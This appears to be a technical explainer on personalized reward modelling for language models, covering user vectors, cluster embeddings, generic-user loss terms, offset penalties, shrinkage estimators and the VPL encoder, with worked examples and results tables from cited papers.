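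A short user vector doesn't prevent overfitting. On a survey dataset in which the typical user gave 225 pairs, LoRe, with vectors of at most 20 numbers, fitted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of held-out ones, below the 64% of the pretrained reward model it started from. With 20 directions, the 200 users' weights come to 4,000 numbers and the shared directions to 81,920, so most of the room for memorising was in the shared directions. The signed method, with vectors of the same lengths and penalties on the size of the shared and personal terms, fitted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of held-out ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* attributes the difference to those penalties, not to capacity. That is plausible, since LoRe with a single direction, which leaves little room to memorise, nearly matched the pretrained model.

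Many designers keep the personal part short anyway. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains personalized reward models partly on answers that nobody has compared, says that methods with user-specific modules deliberately limit the parameters per user so that tens of pairs are enough to fit them. In *PEARL* (2026), however, longer vectors did better even though users had only about 3.3 interactions each. That paper studies a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks an option and observes only the outcome of its own pick. When half of the preferences flipped partway through, vectors of 32 numbers scored 0.642, vectors of 8 scored 0.610, and a version without user features scored 0.612. When only a quarter flipped, the scores were 0.652 for 32 numbers, 0.631 for 8, and 0.644 without user features. The paper attributes the advantage of longer vectors to better regularisation but doesn't test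 this, and the result may not carry over to reward models that read text.

### Clusters as a smaller table

A table of soft prompts grows quickly with the number of users. For PRISM, which has 1,500 participants, Li and colleagues use Llama 3 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. With T_u = 10 and a row for the generic user, the table has 1,501 rows of 40,960 numbers, or about 61 million in total. That is still easy to store, but each row gets only a few labels.

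Li and colleagues' cluster-based user model replaces the free rows with

e_u = V w_u,

where V holds K cluster centres, each the size of a full user embedding, and w_u holds K weights for user u. If a user has a weight of 1 on one centre and 0 on the rest, that user's vector simply is the centre, and everyone with the same weights shares it. In general the weights can be any numbers, so users are blends of the centres and the name "cluster" is a little misleading. Li and colleagues also describe the model as a low-rank approximation of the table, meaning that it writes one large table as the product of two much smaller ones.

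| Table for 1,500 users and a generic user, T_u = 10 | Cluster centres | User rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free row per user | None | 61,480,960 | 61,480,960 |
| K = 10 | 409,600 | 15,010 | 424,610 |
| K = 100 | 4,096,000 | 150,100 | 4,246,100 |

With K = 10, each additional participant adds 10 numbers instead of 40,960. Each label now also moves the centres, which changes the vectors of everyone who gives those centres any weight. A participant with five labels can therefore benefit from a centre that hundreds of others have shaped, provided that some mixture of the centres fits their preferences.

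Li and colleagues call the user model lightweight and say that, for K = 10 on PRISM, it has far less than a tenth as many parameters as the language model has trainable ones. That is true if all eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B are counted, but they trained only low-rank corrections of rank 8 to those weights. If the corrections apply to two matrices per layer, a common default, they contain about 3.4 million numbers. The user model is then about an eighth of that size, and the full table would be 18 times that size.

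Park and colleagues analyze a stricter kind of clustering, in which each person belongs to exactly one cluster and developers tune one language model per cluster. One term in their bound on the total loss grows with the number of clusters, because the data must determine every cluster's parameters. Another term measures how differently the members of a cluster choose, and using more clusters can reduce it. The best number of clusters balances these two terms.

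### Ten workers who care only about length

Li and colleagues ran a real experiment similar to the example of seven readers who like long summaries and three who like short ones. Using TL;DR, a public dataset of Reddit summaries, they randomly assigned 70% of the workers to prefer the longer summary and 30% to prefer the shorter, then replaced everyone's labels to match. They trained on comparisons from the ten workers who had labeled the most. Seven of these workers preferred long summaries, and the three who preferred short ones supplied 29% of the labels.

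Li and colleagues took a GPT-J model already trained to write summaries and tuned it with P-DPO, their version of DPO with user vectors, for two passes over the data with β = 0.5. They then tested it on held-out comparisons. For each summary they computed the implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model assign to it. They counted a comparison as correct when the summary the worker preferred had the higher implicit reward. The accuracies below are for the tuned language model used as a reward model, not for a separate model with its own reward head. All are percentages, and the middle columns average over the workers in each group.

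| Model | All ten workers, pooled | The seven who prefer long | The three who prefer short | Workers not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no user vector | 58.91 | 74.82 | 25.10 | 55.37 |
| Free rows, T_u = 10 | 91.04 | 89.26 | 94.35 | 55.34 |
| Free rows, T_u = 1 | 88.78 | 85.92 | 94.15 | 54.92 |
| Clusters, K = 5, T_u = 10 | 91.12 | 89.24 | 94.78 | 54.55 |
| Clusters, K = 2, T_u = 10 | 72.79 | 82.32 | 51.24 | 55.01 |

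The shared model gets three out of four comparisons wrong for the workers who prefer short summaries. User vectors raise accuracy to 94% for those workers and from 75% to 89% for the majority. The majority's gain is surprising at first, because a shared model could in principle satisfy all seven majority workers perfectly by always scoring the longer summary higher. That rule would be right on 68.5% of the ten workers' test comparisons, almost ten points above the shared model. The conflicting labels seem to have kept the shared model from learning the rule cleanly.

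For workers who weren't in the training data, all five models score about 55%. The models use either the generic vector or no vector for these workers. Always picking the longer summary would score 64% on the same comparisons.

One user token comes within 2.3 points of ten tokens with a tenth of the numbers, and nearly all of the difference comes from the workers who prefer long summaries. Li and colleagues expected ten tokens to do better because more tokens make the user embedding more expressive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ten workers differ in a single yes-or-no fact, which one number could record. Perhaps ten tokens give training more ways to steer a network that has never seen such tokens. Li and colleagues also varied the mixing weight and removed the generic vector from the users' rows, which moved the pooled accuracy by two or three points.

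The result for K = 2 is odd for the same reason. The data contain two kinds of worker, so two centres should be enough, one for each kind, with the generic user somewhere between them. Yet the model ended up at 51% accuracy for the minority, with a standard error of 9.3 points over three workers, so its accuracy varied widely among them. Accuracy also rose much more slowly during training than in the other models. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of flexibility. A failure of training seems more likely, since both centres start at arbitrary values and the majority's labels can pull both towards a preference for long summaries before the minority's weights have separated. With five centres, there is a better chance that one starts in a useful place.

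A larger run used the forty busiest workers, 26 of whom preferred long summaries and 14 short. The thirty additional workers gave only about 490 training labels each. Free rows reached 92.97% accuracy on the forty workers, compared with 54.91% for the shared model. For the 14 workers who preferred short summaries, accuracy rose from 30.61% to 95.14%. Five clusters reached 91.74% with about 205,000 numbers in the user model, compared with 1.7 million for free rows.

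Li and colleagues also had the tuned model write summaries of 50 posts for each of the ten workers. It wrote much longer summaries for the seven who prefer long ones. For the other three, it produced an empty summary every time, though the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, and it is under the simulated rule, since a worker who always picks the shorter summary would prefer an empty one. A real reader who prefers short summaries would be annoyed by an empty one. The vectors captured whether each worker prefers longer or shorter summaries, but the labels contained no information about the length at which that preference should stop.

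The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn and use a user vector when people disagree strongly and consistently, but weak evidence about how long the vector needs to be, because a person who always applies one rule is about the easiest user to describe.

### A bound on the error for k numbers

For users with more complicated tastes, Park and colleagues prove how the error depends on the length of the user vector. Their design applies the reward head to a hidden state that a shared function has shrunk. The user vector has length k, and the original hidden state has a much larger length, d. There are N users with n labels each. Park and colleagues fit the shared function and all the user vectors together by maximum likelihood. They then choose each user's language-model policy cautiously, so that it does well even under the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the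 labels nearly as well as the best one.

The theorem bounds how much reward user i loses by getting this policy instead of the best one for that user. Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, the loss is with high probability at most

C × √( k log M / (N n) + (k + log N) / n ).

M measures how large the family of possible reward functions is, and C measures how well the labelled pairs cover the answers that the best policy would write. The first term comes from learning the shared function and shrinks as the total number of labels, N n, grows. The second comes from learning one person's k numbers and shrinks only as that person provides more labels. For a new user, Park and colleagues keep the shared function fixed and learn only the vector, and the bound is nearly the same.

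When the shared function is linear, log M grows roughly as dk + Nk, the number of entries in one shared d × k matrix plus N user vectors of length k. Without a shared function, each user would need a vector of length d, and log M would grow as Nd. For 1,500 users, d = 4,096 and k = 32, dk + Nk is about 179,000 and Nd is about 6.1 million. The cluster model reduces the count in the same way, with the cluster centres as the shared matrix.

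The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The true rewards have the assumed form, so that k shared features really are enough for everyone.
- Users are diverse: their true vectors spread about evenly over all k dimensions.
- The features are essentially unique, meaning that any two sets of features that predict nearly the same rewards for a diverse group differ only by a rotation.
- There are enough labelled pairs for the sample to reflect how the features vary and vary together, to within about 10%.

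Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for k above 6 and enough labels, there are cases in which no method can get the loss below a constant times √(k/n). Keeping the same guarantee with a vector twice as long therefore takes twice as many labels from each person, and halving the loss takes four times as many. With a linear shared function, their upper bound is looser than the lower bound by a factor of √k, and they leave closing that gap to later work.

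The theorem doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' result, because it doesn't apply to their ten workers. A soft prompt isn't an inner product, and ten people can't be diverse in more than ten dimensions. The simulated workers differ along only one, so in the theorem's terms their k is closer to 1 than to 40,960, and 2,330 labels are far more than are needed to estimate one number. With that many labels, k/n is 0.003 for k = 8 but 17.6 for k = 40,960. The second value is too large to guarantee anything, even before including the constants, which are large and, for the Bradley–Terry model, grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

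## Training each user's vector around a generic user

A handful of labels can't pin down thousands of free numbers, so many designs let everyone's labels settle most of a user's vector and use the person's own labels only for the difference. Li and colleagues write the vector of a known user as

e_u = e_0 + o_u.

The generic user vector e_0 is shared by all users, and the model also uses it for unknown users. The user offset o_u is specific to user u. Li and colleagues intend e_0 to hold what people have in common, such as a preference for factual and safe answers. Both vectors have the same number of dimensions as the user vector. In the toy table, where each reader has a single number for how much length counts, e_0 might be 0.85. A reader with e_u = 3 then has an offset of 2.15, and one with e_u = −3 has an offset of −3.85.

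Any set of user vectors can be written as e_u = e_0 + o_u, a generic vector plus an offset for each user, so the formula alone doesn't restrict which vectors the model can learn. It does change how training updates them. Because e_u is a sum, a label from user u has the same gradient with respect to e_0 as with respect to o_u. Each label therefore contributes a gradient to the generic vector and to the offset of the user who gave it, but to no other offset.

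Suppose e_0 and all the offsets start at zero and each of the ten summary readers supplies one label. Under plain gradient descent, each of the seven who prefer the long summary adds one unit to e_0 and one to their own offset, and each of the other three subtracts one from both. This leaves e_0 at 4, the seven readers' vectors at 5, and the three dissenters' vectors at 3, so the dissenters' vectors have moved in the wrong direction. Later steps correct this, because the model now gives the dissenters' choices low probabilities, which makes the gradients from their labels larger. A dissenter with hundreds of labels ends up with a vector that fits their preferences, while the vector of a dissenter with two labels gets little correction and stays near the majority's. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

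### The loss with and without the id

Li and colleagues train the model on every label twice, once with the user's id and once with the id of the unknown user, u_0:

L = −α log σ(r(x, y1, u) − r(x, y2, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, y1, u_0) − r(x, y2, u_0)).

As before, y1 is the answer that user u chose. The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. The user term is the part of the loss with the real id, and the generic term is the part with u_0. Suppose the model scores y1 higher than the other answer by 2 for user u and by 0.5 for the generic user. Before weighting, the user term is then 0.13 and the generic term is 0.47. With α = 0.5, the loss for this label is 0.30.

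The same method works for other preference losses. P-DPO replaces r above with the implicit rewards of the user-conditioned language model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train a Llama model on PRISM. Its user vectors are mixtures of shared centres, so they have no separate offsets, and the generic user has its own mixture.

Randomly hiding the id would give the same loss on average. Each time a label comes up in training, the program keeps the id with probability α and otherwise replaces it with u_0. The expected loss is α times the user term plus (1 − α) times the generic term, as in the formula above, and the expected gradient also matches. Hiding the id makes each step somewhat noisier, but with a soft prompt it takes less compute, since the program runs the network twice per comparison instead of four times. With a reward head it saves no compute, because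 both terms use the same hidden states.

The generic user is like an eleventh annotator who submitted a copy of everyone's labels. Its vector learns to predict the pooled choices, so the vote-share result for shared reward models applies to it, with the same limits.

### What the generic term regularizes

The offset o_u doesn't appear in the generic term, so the term's gradient with respect to o_u is zero. The term therefore doesn't keep each user close to the average.

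Suppose the toy reward head's features are fixed, and a user picks the more detailed answer in 9 of 10 comparisons, where that answer always leads by one unit of detail. The user's coefficient for detail is e_u. The user term is smallest when σ(e_u) = 0.9, so e_u = 2.20. The generic term pulls e_0 toward the value that fits users as a whole. If that value is 0.5, the offset is 1.70, and if it is −1, the offset is 3.20. The user's total is 2.20 whatever the generic value is, for any α above zero.

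Lowering α shrinks the offset's gradient in proportion. Under plain gradient descent, offsets would then grow more slowly relative to e_0, which matters if training stops early. But AdamW divides each entry's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the constant factor α nearly cancels.

The generic term determines e_0, which the user term leaves open. With α = 1, only the user term remains, and one could add any vector to e_0 and subtract it from every offset without changing any known user's vector or the loss. The generic term also trains the shared network on each label a second time without the user's id, so the network learns to give sensible scores when no user offset is added to e_0. Memorising who made a choice doesn't reduce the generic term, so this term favours features that predict choices across people.

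α would be irrelevant if the network were flexible enough to treat every user as a separate case. The network could then fit each person's choices and the pooled choices independently, minimizing both terms at once. α matters only because the network has limited capacity, the labels are few and training stops at some point. Theory therefore gives little guidance on which value is best.

### The ten-worker reward model

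In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Li and colleagues tested the loss on a reward model and called the method P-RM. They trained GPT-J on 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active annotators in the Reddit summary data, using the annotators' real choices. The user vector was a soft prompt. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons on which each model scored the chosen summary higher. For annotators who weren't in the training data, the personalized models used e_0.

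| Model | The ten training workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no user vector | 60.27 | 59.20 |
| P-RM, α = 1 | 58.59 | 57.10 |
| P-RM, α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 60.65 |

The ten workers have 4,921 test comparisons, so each accuracy in the first column has a standard error of about 0.7 points. P-RM with α = 0.5 gains 1.45 points over the shared model, or about 71 comparisons. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.0 points, and the gain would be one and a half standard errors. Both models judged the same comparisons and presumably share many mistakes, which would make the standard error smaller. It would be about 0.6 points if they disagreed on a fifth of the comparisons. These standard errors account only for the choice of test comparisons. Retraining the same model also changes the result. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, runs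 with an extra user token varied by almost a point.

The second column is a bigger problem for the claim that the model learned individual tastes. Accuracy on other workers also rose by 1.45 points, even though the model had no personal vectors for them. The shared model and P-RM with α = 0.5 both did 1.07 points better on the ten training workers than on other workers, so whatever raised the accuracy seems to have helped both groups equally. It could be the extra trainable token, a regularizing effect of training with ids on half of the loss, or luck. The noise is large enough that the offsets could still have added a point or so. A more direct test would score each training worker's comparisons twice, once with e_u and once with e_0.

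The evidence for the generic term is stronger. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the ten workers and by 3.6 on the others. Both gains exceed three standard errors, even if the errors are independent. With α = 1, the model did worse than the shared one even on the workers whose ids it was trained on. It may have used the ids to memorise individual choices, many of them close calls, while learning less about what makes a summary good.

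Li and colleagues dropped this experiment from the later version of their paper. That version keeps the P-RM loss in an appendix as one way to use a user model, and all its results come from P-DPO.

### The mixing weight when preferences conflict

The later version tests the mixing weight on the simulated workers who care only about length, and there the ranking reverses. All three models below use ten user tokens and free rows. The accuracies are for the implicit reward, in percent.

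| Setting | All ten workers, pooled | The seven who prefer long | The three who prefer short | Workers not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_0 + o_u, α = 0.5 | 91.04 | 89.26 | 94.35 | 55.34 |
| e_0 + o_u, α = 1 | 93.54 | 92.37 | 95.23 | 54.87 |
| o_u alone, α = 0.5 | 88.88 | 87.13 | 91.96 | 54.77 |

Dropping the generic term (α = 1) adds 2.5 points of accuracy for the ten workers, several times the sampling error at this level of accuracy. Accuracy for new users is only half a point lower at the end of training, but it fluctuated widely during training with α = 1 and much less with α = 0.5, so the final figure depends on when training stopped. These fluctuations would be expected if no part of the loss runs the network on e_0 by itself, because scores for the generic user would then change as a side effect of fitting the ten workers.

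Removing e_0 from the users' vectors, so that e_u = o_u, lowers the pooled accuracy by 2.2 points and makes accuracy rise more slowly during training. The generic user still has its own row and the generic term, but the ten workers no longer benefit from it. The drop in accuracy is similar for workers who prefer long summaries and those who prefer short ones, so e_0 can't be helping only by passing the majority's taste to everyone. Perhaps early in training it moves all ten vectors into a region where the network responds to user tokens at all.

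The best α probably depends on how much the users disagree. If a network starts by giving every summary the same score, each label in the first training step pushes the score for a given length up or down with a strength of 0.5. In the user term, a reader's labels all push the same way. In the generic term, the seven readers' labels and the three readers' labels partly cancel, and the average push is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. If nine of ten readers agreed, it would be 0.4, nearly as strong as in the user term. If they split evenly, it would be zero, so the generic term would give no information about length and would only add noise to the weights that all users share.

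When people mostly agree, however, pooled labels are good evidence about each of them, and the generic term directs the network to the qualities they agree on. A small α then makes predictions for the known users only slightly worse. Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without regard to the rater fail to capture how people vary, which is consistent with this because setting α = 0 trains features that way.

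The two experiments fit this account, because the simulated workers disagree as sharply as possible and the real annotators presumably disagree much less. But one experiment trained a reward model on noisy human choices, while the other trained a language model on choices that always follow a rule. Noise alone could explain the reversal, since memorising a perfectly consistent worker's labels does no harm. Testing several values of α on real labels at several levels of disagreement would separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Either way, a developer who expects new users has a reason to keep α below 1, because the model has only the generic vector for them at first.

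### A penalty on the offset

One can keep each user's vector near the generic user's vector e_0 by adding a penalty of ½λ|o_u|², where o_u is the user's offset from e_0, to the sum of the user's losses. The larger λ is, the more evidence it takes to move the user's vector away from e_0.

Return to the user who picks the more detailed answer in 9 of 10 comparisons, and let the generic coefficient for detail be zero, so that o is the user's whole coefficient. With k choices of the more detailed answer out of n, the loss is

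−k log σ(o) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(o)) + ½λo²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

nσ(o) − k + λo = 0.

Without the penalty, this is the earlier vote-share condition, σ(o) = k/n. With λ = 1 and 9 choices out of 10, the solution is o ≈ 1.24, since σ(1.24) ≈ 0.776 and 10 × 0.776 − 9 + 1.24 ≈ 0.

| Choices of the more detailed answer | Coefficient without a penalty | Coefficient with λ = 1 | Predicted probability with λ = 1 |
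|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| 10 of 10 | Grows without limit | 1.63 | 0.84 |

The penalty stays the same size while the evidence grows with every label, so its effect is small after a hundred labels but still substantial after ten. It also keeps the coefficient finite for a user who has been perfectly consistent so far. Without the penalty, ten identical choices out of ten would push the coefficient toward infinity and the predicted probability toward 1.

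If the crowd likes detail and e_0 is 1, the user with 9 choices out of 10 ends up at a total of 1.63 instead of 1.24. A user with no labels stays at e_0. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* instead penalizes the whole user vector, which pulls a new user toward zero, and a reward head of zero gives every answer the same score. Penalizing only the offset pulls the new user toward the crowd's preferences, which are nearly always a better guess.

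The penalty also determines e_0. A known user's scores depend only on e_u, so for given user vectors the best e_0 is the one that minimizes the total squared offset, which is the average of the user vectors. For seven readers at 3 and three at −3, the average is 1.2, and the generic user prefers the long summary with probability 0.77. The generic term would put e_0 at 0.85 and the probability at 0.70. The average also weights all users equally, whereas the generic term weights them by how many labels they supplied. In Li and colleagues' data, the busiest annotator supplied 23% of the labels and would have 23% of the influence on e_0 under the generic term, compared with 10% under the penalty.

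A squared penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any labels, that offsets follow a bell curve around zero with variance 1/λ. (Models that infer the user vector with an encoder usually have a related penalty, a KL divergence that keeps the inferred distribution close to a prior.) If the variance of tastes across users is known, there is no need to guess λ. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the classical formula for this, in which the final estimate gives the user's own fit the weight

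ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

and gives the population mean the rest. Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of one person's estimate. For the example with λ = 1, τ² is 1. Ten labels at a 90% rate give V = 1/(10 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.11 and a weight of 0.47, so the estimate is 1.04. A hundred labels give a weight of 0.90 and an estimate of 1.98. The exact answers were 1.24 and 1.99, so the formula is a little too cautious with ten labels and almost right with a hundred. It also shows how shrinkage should depend on disagreement: when people hardly differ, τ² is small and nearly all the weight goes to the crowd.

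When the network trains at the same time, training can lower a penalty on o_u by shrinking the user vectors and enlarging the shared features to match. Unless something also limits the features, the penalty can fall this way without bringing any user closer to the generic user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* avoids this by penalizing |V o_u|², the squared size of the change that the offset makes to the user's full-length reward head. Rescaling the features doesn't change this product. The penalty is even harder to interpret with a soft prompt, because a small offset can change the score a lot after passing through every layer.

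### Tests of explicit penalties

Raj applied the formula to PRISM, where participants rated answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A shared reward model scored the answers, and Raj fitted a slope and a baseline for each person to convert those scores into that person's ratings. Across 1,394 participants, using one slope and baseline for everybody gave a typical error of 25.52 rating points. Separate fits reduced it to 23.73, and shrinking those fits toward the population reduced it to 23.33, with 77% of participants having a lower error than under separate fits. Most of the gain came from fitting each person separately, and shrinkage added about a fifth.

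Using personal baselines and slopes didn't change which of two answers the model preferred, because the baseline cancels in any comparison and a positive slope can't reverse the order. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with both the shared values and the shrunken personal ones. Raj's method corrects for how people use a rating scale, so its results show that shrinkage helps with small samples but are no evidence that people's tastes differ.

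The study closest to the worked case is *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It gave each of 631 real users of an image-generation site 50 weights on shared visual features. Each user's weights were the sum of a common vector G and a personal offset b_u, with a squared penalty on the offset. The study fitted G and the offsets together and tested each user on 50 held-out choices. For users with 31 to 60 training pairs, this gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for fitting each user separately with a pull toward a global vector estimated beforehand, and 69.3% for using one set of weights for everyone.

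Personal weights therefore added almost eight points, and fitting them jointly with G added less than one. The gain from joint fitting was expected to be small, since both versions shrink each person's vector toward a common one. Joint fitting added 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 pairs but made no difference for those with 11 to 20, who should benefit most from other people's data. That group had only 66 people, so the result may be noise.

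Bai and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with a weight of 0.03 and fell steadily to about 74.7% at a weight of 1. The best weight depends on the scale of the features, so 0.03 won't necessarily suit other models. But the results show that when people's tastes differ, too strong a penalty can lose much of the accuracy gained from personal weights.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* found almost no benefit from user offsets on Community Alignment, the survey data that LoRe overfitted. It ran the direct test that the P-RM experiment lacked, scoring held-out choices with each user's full vector and again with every offset set to zero, and the results differed by less than 0.1 points. To check whether the penalty had shrunk the offsets too much, the researchers repeated the comparison at nine penalty weights from 0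 to 16. The difference stayed within the noise at every weight, including with no penalty. Their main tuning run selected an offset penalty weight of 10, the largest value on the grid, but neighbouring settings differed by only about 0.1 points in accuracy, so the choice means little.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. The researchers took the embeddings of PRISM's real answers and added an artificial preference that split users into two opposed groups. With 15 pairs per user, each user's own direction predicted about 88% of held-out choices, compared with about 57% for a single shared direction.

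## Inferring a vector for someone new from a few labels

A lookup table has no row for a person who wasn't in the training data. A developer can give that person the generic user vector, fit a new vector to their labels while keeping the shared network frozen, or train a second network, called an encoder, that maps a few labelled pairs to a vector.

The generic vector needs no labels from a new user, but it provides no personalization. Li and colleagues argue that a model with no information about the user can't do better than an ordinary shared one, so they count it as a success that their generic user received summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO. If the new user has written a self-description, their design can also place that text's token vectors beside the generic vector, which gives the model some information about the user before the first label arrives.

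### Fitting a new vector with the network frozen

For a new user, Barreto and colleagues hold the reward features fixed and fit only the weights, which amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The loss is convex, so finding a good fit doesn't depend on the starting point, and this is one of their reasons for using a reward head. But with ten labels and 32 features, many weight vectors usually fit every choice, so the result depends on a regularization penalty or on when fitting stops. With a soft prompt, the loss isn't convex, and each fitting step requires a forward and backward pass through the whole language model.

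The frozen features also have to cover the new person's tastes, and how well they do depends on how many people supplied the training labels. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's training loss can lie from its loss on the whole population. The bound falls roughly as 1/√m as the number of raters m grows, but if m is fixed, it approaches a constant above zero however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest when as many raters as possible give one label each. One label is too few to fit a rater's own vector, which the bound doesn't account for, but the result is still a reason to recruit more people and ask each for fewer labels. In the paper's simulations, about 30 labels were enough to adapt the model well to a new user.

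Fitting takes longer than running an encoder. Lee and colleagues measured 83 to 114 milliseconds per new user for three methods that fit weights by gradient descent, compared with 0.2 for VPL's encoder and 0.6 for their own. For a million users, the slowest method would take more than 30 hours and their encoder under ten minutes. These times exclude processing the labelled answers with a language model, which both approaches require. Thirty hours of computing for a million people isn't much, so speed alone is a weak reason to train an encoder.

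### Why a few labels can be enough

A better reason is that an encoder can use what it learned from other people. Suppose 70% of readers prefer long summaries and 30% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their own taste 95% of the time. A new reader picks a short summary. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this reader belongs to the minority rises from 30% to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89,

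and a second short choice raises it to 0.99. Two labels settle the matter because we know in advance that there are only two kinds of reader. A row fitted from scratch has no such knowledge and needs many more labels to become equally certain.

Real users supply few labels. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from people who had each labelled at least five pairs. The median user had 7 pairs in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 22 in PRISM. They also point out that a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, since a person may have picked an answer for its content or its style. Data from other users can help here too, because some reasons are more common than others.

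An encoder needs training data in which many people each labelled several pairs, and it works best for newcomers who resemble those people. If someone's tastes fit none of the kinds in the training data, the encoder will probably place that person near a familiar kind. With enough labels, a fitted row can move away from the familiar kinds, at least as far as the frozen features allow.

### Variational preference learning, step by step

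Poddar and colleagues built the best-known encoder of this type, variational preference learning (VPL). They call the user vector z. For a user with N labelled pairs, the encoder works as follows.

1. A pretrained language model processes the prompt together with each answer, and the program stores the last token's final hidden state. It does this once for the whole dataset, and training never changes the stored vectors.
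2. A pair encoder, which is a perceptron with two layers, takes the stored vectors of the chosen and the rejected answer and outputs one vector h_i for the pair. The label enters through the order of the two inputs.
3. A self-attention layer combines h_1 to h_N, so that the weight of each pair can depend on the others. The result is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of z. Together they define a Gaussian distribution, which expresses a best guess about the user and the uncertainty around it.
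4. The program draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard Gaussian. Because z is a simple function of μ and σ, gradients can flow back through it into the encoder.
5. A language model with trainable low-rank corrections processes the new prompt and answer, and the program joins z to the resulting representation.
6. A small perceptron turns the joined vector into the score r(x, y, z). The program scores the other answer with the same z, and the sigmoid of the difference is the predicted probability.

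The model stores nothing for each person. For someone new, the program runs steps 1 to 4 on that person's pairs and can then reuse z for every later answer.

### The training objective and its pull toward a generic user

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each label averaged over all possible values of z, but that average is an integral with no practical solution. Poddar and colleagues maximize a lower bound on its logarithm instead. For user u with labelled pairs D_u, and a further label on which u chose y1 over y2, the objective is

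E[log σ(r(x, y1, z) − r(x, y2, z))] − β KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's Gaussian, E averages over draws of z from q, and p is the prior, which is the same for every user. The σ in front of the bracket is the sigmoid, not the standard deviation. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from the prior. With β = 1 the expression is a true lower bound.

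For a standard Gaussian prior, the KL divergence is

½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²).

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. An entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 adds 0.5, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises that to 0.82. The term therefore increases whenever the encoder moves a mean away from 0 or narrows a standard deviation below 1, and this lowers the total loss only if the predictions improve enough to outweigh the increase. If a person's labels carry little information, q stays close to the prior, and z is little more than a random draw that is unrelated to the person. The network then does best by making predictions that suit the population as a whole, so the prior takes the place of the generic vector e_0.

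The part of the KL term that involves μ is ½βμ², the same as the squared penalty on a user offset with λ = β. Rescaling the vectors during training can defeat the squared penalty, but the noise in VPL prevents this. Shrinking μ alone would make the signal weak relative to the noise, and shrinking σ as well makes −ln σ² large. An entry with μ and σ both equal to 0.1 adds 1.81 to the divergence, compared with 0.5 when both are 1, although the signal-to-noise ratio is the same.

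The strength of the pull, β, varied widely. In their simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues moved β between 0 and 1 during training and also learned the prior's mean and variance, which made training more stable. In the language experiments, β was 0.0001 on one dataset and 0 on the other. With β = 0 there is no pull, and nothing in the loss stops σ from shrinking until the encoder gives practically the same z every time it sees the same labels. The results on the second dataset therefore show what an encoder can do without the KL term, but they are no evidence that the term helps. Later tests found that z often carries no information about the user.

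### Varying the context

The labelled pairs from which the encoder infers z are called the context. As the datasets grew, Poddar and colleagues found that they had to train on each label several times with different contexts. They made four or eight copies of every label and drew a context for each copy from a larger pool of the same user's pairs. The pool held 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. With eight pairs per context, a pool of 100 allows about 186 billion contexts, and a pool of 16 allows 12,870.

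They call this step essential but don't explain why. A likely reason is that a network that always saw the same eight pairs with a given label could memorise the combination. When the context keeps changing, the encoder has to find what a user's pairs have in common.

### Choosing informative questions

Some questions tell you nothing about a person because everyone answers them alike. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, worked out the effect for a population in which half the people always choose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. If helpfulness and honesty have correlation ρ across answers, then after one labelled pair even the best possible guess about a person's type is wrong with probability

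1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π).

With one random labeled pair, the probability of inferring the wrong type is half the share of pairs on which the two types agree, because a label on such a pair leaves a 50% chance of guessing wrong. A label on a contested pair, where the types disagree, identifies the type. The error is zero at ρ = −1, where every pair is contested, 25% at ρ = 0, 37% at ρ = 0.7 and 50% at ρ = 1. More pairs reduce the error quickly because one contested pair is enough. At ρ = 0.7, where only a quarter of pairs are contested, eight random pairs reduce it to about 5%.

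Actual encoders learn less from each label than an ideal observer would. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained one on simulated users of two equally common types, whose choices follow fixed rules. A single model shared by all users gets 75% of these choices right, which implies that the types disagree on half the pairs. An ideal observer would also be right 75% of the time until it saw the user's choice on one of those pairs, and always right afterwards. Its expected accuracy after n random pairs is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5ⁿ.

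| Labelled pairs from the user | Encoder's accuracy (%) | Ideal observer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 100.0 |

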